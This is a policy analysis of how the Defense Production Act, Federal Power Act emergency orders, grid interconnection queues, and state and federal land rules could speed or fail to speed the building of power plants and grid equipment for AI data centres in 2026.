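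In May 2023, South32's Hermosa project in Arizona, which would produce zinc, manganese and silver, became the first mine the government put on a public timetable designed to speed up permits. The time Hermosa takes to go from permit to first metal will be better evidence of what faster approvals can achieve than another average calculated from mines that haven't opened.

Gallium production should be the first to show whether by-product plants can be built in a few years. Japan and Russia were the only producers of primary gallium outside China in 2025, and together they produced about 9 tonnes. If plants can be built that quickly, output outside China should pass 60 tonnes well before the test case ends. Output still close to 9 tonnes in 2028 would mean that even the easiest of these metals is harder to expand than one would expect from the chemistry.

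## What emergency powers can speed up and what they cannot

A president starting an energy mobilisation would rely mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government move urgent orders to the front of a factory's queue and pay companies to build new factories. President Trump has used the second power for electricity since April 2026, with $1 billion to spend. By late October his administration had promised most of the money to coal, power lines, a gas pipeline and oil refineries, and none to a factory that makes turbines or transformers.

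The DPA is also about to expire. Most of its powers end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them.

### Priority ratings and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. In 1953 it let several of the original powers lapse, including those to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore can't use the DPA to seize a turbine or cap its price.

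The government can still give orders priority ratings. A company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and fill it before unrated ones, even if that delays another customer's delivery. It then passes the rating on to its suppliers for the parts it needs. Most rated orders carry a DO rating, and a few urgent programmes have the higher DX rating, which the U.S.-China commission wants for AI. A separate clause extends ratings beyond weapons to equipment that expands the country's energy supply, so a private gas plant could qualify if the president found its turbines scarce and essential.

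Allocation goes further. The government decides how much of a material each group of users gets, as it did with steel, copper and aluminium in 1943. Before controlling a civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. He must also find that meeting defence needs would otherwise disrupt the market enough to cause "appreciable hardship", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). These findings would be hard to justify for data-centre copper while Chile is still selling copper.

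A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would allow ratings only during a declared emergency. The bill would change little now, because President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office.

### What happens to a transformer order

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory makes 10 large transformers a year and has orders for 25. A new buyer waits two and a half years, which is about today's average. An AI programme then orders 10 more. The government can give the programme a rating, pay to double the factory's output within two years, or do both:

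| Government action | Programme has all 10 after | Other buyers have all 25 after | Transformers made in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 50 |
| Priority rating | 1 year | 3.5 years | 50 |
| Doubling the factory | 2.75 years | 2.25 years | 80 |
| Both | 1 year | 2.75 years | 80 |

The priority rating gets the programme its transformers two and a half years sooner, but it delays every other buyer by a year because it doesn't increase the country's supply. Doubling the factory's capacity helps all buyers, but only once the new machines are running.

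The rating also helps a large programme much less. If the programme ordered 100 transformers instead of 10, the last would arrive after ten years even with nobody else in the queue. With the bigger factory, it would arrive after six years.

Most large transformers are also imported, and an American rating doesn't bind a factory in another country. The government could ask an allied government for help, but it would be asking for a transformer that another customer had ordered. Ratings work best for small, hard-to-get items from domestic suppliers, such as a circuit breaker that is holding up an otherwise finished substation. The Manhattan Project used its top rating mostly for such items.

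### How the government can pay for a factory

Section 303 of the DPA allows the government to buy a product, promise to buy it later or subsidise its production. The government can also install equipment in a private factory (Northey and Marshall, 2026, *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*). Two neighbouring sections allow loans and loan guarantees.

The promise to buy is probably the most useful of these for transformers and turbines, because it protects manufacturers if demand collapses and may cost the government nothing.

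Section 303 support worth more than $50 million for any one shortage normally needs an act of Congress, and the fund that pays for it can't carry more than $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next. The House bill would raise the carryover limit to $2 billion and drop the need for an act of Congress. Even $2 billion is small compared with the $46 billion cost of the turbines in the 100 GW test case.

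### The determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed five determinations under section 303, covering grid equipment, natural gas, coal and baseload power, petroleum, and large-scale energy infrastructure. A determination is a formal finding that allows the government to spend money under that section, but it doesn't order any company to do anything.

The grid determination, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), is well aimed. It covers transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, substations and "electrical core steel", along with the raw materials and tools for making them. President Trump found that all of these are essential to national defence, that industry alone can't supply them in time, and that section 303 support is the most practical remedy. The determination on large-scale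 infrastructure is broader, covering engineering, site preparation, permitting work and domestic manufacturing, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. Gas turbine factories could also qualify for support, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* (2026).

President Trump also waived most of the usual conditions, including the $50 million limit. He cited both the energy emergency and a shortage that would "severely impair national defense capability". If a court decided that the emergency wasn't genuine, the government could still rely on the shortage.

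The Center for Biological Diversity called the determinations unlawful, and energy lawyer Scott Kiplinger thought that stretching the DPA by presidential memorandum could invite lawsuits, according to S&P Global's *Impact of Trump's Defense Production Act move to boost energy supplies uncertain* (2026). A company that is offered a five-year purchase commitment would have to consider whether the commitment would survive a court case or a new president.

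A Defense Production Act determination without funding achieves very little. President Biden issued one for transformers in June 2022, and almost four years later buyers were still waiting up to 40 months for delivery.

### Where the $1 billion is going

The money comes from the budget law of July 2025 and is available until 30 September 2027, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) explains. These are the awards announced by late October 2026:

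| Date | Purpose | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 13 existing coal plants | $425 million |
| 4 June | Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| 5 October | New 223-mile power line in Alaska | $150 million |
| 16 October | Upgrades to power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| 19 October | Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| 22 October | Oil refineries | $150 million |

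The awards add up to $892 million, which would leave $108 million for everything else. Most of the projects are far from finished. When the Department of Energy announced the last award in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), it had not yet chosen the refineries.

The coal money is the largest item. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Unleashing Beautiful, Clean Coal* credits it with saving more than 14 GW of capacity, at about $30 per kilowatt. That would be very cheap if all the plants were about to close, but some owners would probably have kept theirs open anyway because electricity prices are rising. The plants are already part of today's supply, so they add no new supply to the test case.

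The Virginia project comes closer to adding supply. Over four years, crews will fit better conductors to existing lines and install sensors that show how much current the lines can safely carry, which is more on a cool or windy day. This should add 290 MW of transmission capacity one to four years sooner than ordinary upgrades would, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026). The federal share is about $170 per kilowatt, a twentieth of the price of a gas plant at Portsmouth, but the project does not generate any electricity.

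Roll Call noted that senior officials announced several of the October awards alongside Republican candidates in close races. The projects may still be good, but a government that spreads money across districts will find it hard to spend enough on the few foundries and transformer factories that the test case needs.

Money is also available outside the DPA. The same budget law gave the Department of Energy $200 billion of lending authority until 2028, with priority for projects that raise energy supply. That is more than half the $360 billion price of the test case's power plants. A loan helps a utility that can't borrow cheaply, but it does less for a turbine maker that could already borrow and is worried about having to repay after demand has collapsed.

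### A law with days to run

The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress has revived or extended it three times since then, never by more than about eight months. The latest extension was part of a stopgap budget signed on 2 September 2026. The budget's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. On 30 November, Congress still had not passed another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has suggested funding the government until the end of March.

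A short lapse would do limited harm. Companies would keep filling existing rated contracts, but agencies couldn't award new ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Repeated short extensions matter more than a short lapse to a company deciding whether to build a factory that takes three years to open.

The stopgap also holds most programmes at their 2026 budgets, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion of DPA money for 2027, including $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials. An increase on that scale will have to wait for a full budget.

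### Orders that keep old plants running

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary intervene in a war, or when electricity demand jumps or supply runs short. He can order a plant to generate, or order utilities to connect their systems temporarily and deliver electricity where it is needed. The orders typically last up to 90 days, and he can renew them.

Congress wrote this power for storms and sudden breakdowns. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also used it to stop old coal plants from closing. In March 2026, for example, the department ordered TransAlta to keep available a coal unit at Centralia in Washington state that had been due to shut in 2025. Opponents have challenged such orders, and a federal court was hearing the case in June, according to the trade magazine ENR.

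These orders work quickly because the plant, its grid connection and its staff are already in place. They preserve capacity that would otherwise be lost, which is useful when demand is rising, but a 90-day order cannot get a new plant built. If the old plant costs more to run than it earns, electricity customers generally cover the loss.

Section 202(c) is probably also the nearest thing in current law to Berg and Ho's plan to take power from plants near a national AI cluster. The secretary could try to order those plants to supply the cluster, and would have to renew the order once to cover a 100-day training run. But diverting electricity from other customers to a single one would be a new use of the law, and a court might well block it.

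The DPA can also bring existing equipment back into service. In March the administration used it to order Sable Offshore to restart an oil field and pipeline off the coast of southern California, and oil was flowing by the 16th.

### Joining the grid, step by step

Neither law does much to speed up interconnection. Current spreads over every available path, so a new plant changes the flow of electricity across a whole region, and the grid operator has to check the effects before the plant can connect.

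The developer applies to connect a power plant to the grid, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. The grid operator groups the application with others and models the grid with all the proposed plants running, in several seasons and with various lines out of service. Wherever a line or transformer would overload, the operator specifies an upgrade and divides the cost among the plants responsible. Developers unwilling to pay their share drop out. The operator then reruns the study for those who remain, produces a detailed design and signs an agreement with each. Finally, the local utility builds the upgrades, which also require transformers and breakers.

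The dropouts cause much of the trouble. Suppose three plants share a $60 million upgrade, at $20 million each. If one withdraws, the other two owe $30 million each. If that drives out a second, the last owes the full $60 million and may leave too. Each departure can also change the results for plants further down the queue.

The median time from applying to connect to the grid to starting operation rose from less than 20 months for plants that opened in 2005 to 55 months for those that opened in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,600 GW in the queues at the end of 2023, twice the combined capacity of all the plants in the country. Grid operators used to study a modest number of large plants, but now study thousands of solar, wind and battery projects. Many of these are speculative, because applying has been the only reliable way to find out what a connection would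 cost. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Earlier plants have also taken the easy places to connect, so new projects need bigger grid upgrades.

In 2023, federal regulators ordered grid operators to study projects in batches, require larger deposits and meet deadlines. This should reduce the number of speculative projects, but it can't remove all of the 55 months, because they include construction and any time the developer spent looking for money or waiting for equipment.

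### The federal regulator and large users

A data centre needs its own study, usually by the local utility. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large users. Sofi reports that FERC wants more transparency and better protection against costs being shifted to other customers. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority.

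PJM, the largest of the six, responded in August with a plan to stop buying capacity for new large users, such as data centres, that are not backed by new power plants. The change would start with the auction for 2029–30, and these users would get an interim service instead.

This is fairer to households, who would no longer pay to reserve power for a data centre that might never open. It also gives AI companies a strong reason to build power plants. But a company that leaves PJM's queue to build its own gas plant then has to join GE Vernova's queue for turbines.

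### What states and towns decide

FERC regulates wholesale electricity and transmission between states. States decide what households pay, how utilities divide the cost of local lines, and usually where power plants may go. Towns and counties control zoning. A presidential determination changes none of this. Pablo Carrillo, a lawyer writing for Squire Patton Boggs, doesn't read the April documents as waiving the permits, siting approvals or environmental reviews that a project may need (Carrillo (2026), in *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion*).

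New York imposed its moratorium less than three months after President Trump declared the grid a matter of national defence. The state has also opposed the Constitution Pipeline, a 125-mile gas line due to receive $42 million of DPA money. Federal money can pay for pipe, but a pipe shortage did not stall the project.

Pennsylvania has been less hostile but has still added conditions. Since November 2025 its utility commission has had to check the demand forecasts that utilities send to PJM. The governor's August order on fast-track permits requires developers to make binding commitments to pay for the infrastructure they need.

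Anger over electricity bills is behind most of this. In August the Senate Republicans' campaign organisation warned in a memo that opposition to data centres was hurting their candidate in Ohio and could spread to other races. Large technology companies had signed a White House pledge in March to pay the full cost of their power. The pledge is not binding, and a company that wants to keep it still needs a state commission to approve rates that charge it the full cost.

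Protecting households from high prices can also slow construction. After Pennsylvania complained about rising costs, PJM agreed to a ceiling on its auction prices. PJM's market monitor estimates that the auction for 2027–28 would have cost $26.3 billion without the restrictions, instead of $16.4 billion. Customers kept almost $10 billion that would otherwise have gone to power plant owners, some of whom might have used the higher price to justify building new plants.

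### Federal land

The government can avoid local zoning by building on its own land. The 16 sites that the Department of Energy offered for data centres in 2025 include its three former uranium enrichment complexes, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, which have large areas of industrial land. If the complexes' grid connections could still carry the 5.4 GW planned in the 1950s, they could supply about a twentieth of the test case.

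Data centres on federal sites would still need a source of power. At Portsmouth that means new gas plants, which have to go through Ohio's regulators like any other gas plants. State air permits and grid studies also apply on federal land. The sites help developers avoid disputes with county boards, but there are only 16 of them.

Federal backing can also go to sites with few other advantages. In June the department used money outside the DPA to support two new coal plants for data centres. Latitude Media reported that one of them, a 1.25 GW project in Alaska, would be 70 miles from the nearest transmission line and would burn coal from a mine that doesn't exist yet. Neither plant appeared to have its main permits or a data-centre company committed to buying the power.

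### Permission or equipment

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and much of the gas industry think permission is the main obstacle. xAI's quick start in Southaven without a permit is their best evidence. Turbine makers and many analysts see equipment as the bigger obstacle, and can point to six years of orders at GE Vernova and long waits for transformers that continued after Biden's Defense Production Act determination.

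Which of them is right for a given plant depends on when the developer orders its equipment. Suppose approvals take three years, a turbine takes four years from the order, and the crew needs another year to finish after it arrives:

Turbine ordered after approval: 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 years

Turbine ordered on the first day: 4 + 1 = 5 years

Halving the approval time saves a year and a half for a developer that waits for approval before ordering its turbine, but nothing for one that orders early. AI companies can afford to order early and risk being refused. A small utility usually can't, so quicker permits help it more. If the government promised to take over the turbine if the plant isn't built, the utility could also order early, which would save it three years without changing any permit rules.

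Nationally, equipment limits how many gas plants can open by 2031, however quickly regulators approve them. If every state halved its approval times, more developers would be ready to order turbines and the queue for them would get longer. Land, permits and grid connections matter much more for solar and batteries, because factories can make far more panels and batteries than American developers install. A mobilisation that used emergency law to change the rules would therefore tend to produce solar farms, while one that used section 303 would tend to produce gas plants, a few years later.

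Plants that already have a signed connection agreement would provide the clearest evidence of whether the queue or equipment supply is the main constraint. If most of them start construction within a few months, the queue was holding them back. If they sit idle waiting for turbines and breakers, faster studies will only move the wait to a later stage. Gas plants in Texas, where approvals are generally quicker, should open years sooner than similar plants in PJM if permission is the main obstacle, and at about the same time if they are all waiting for equipment from the same factories.
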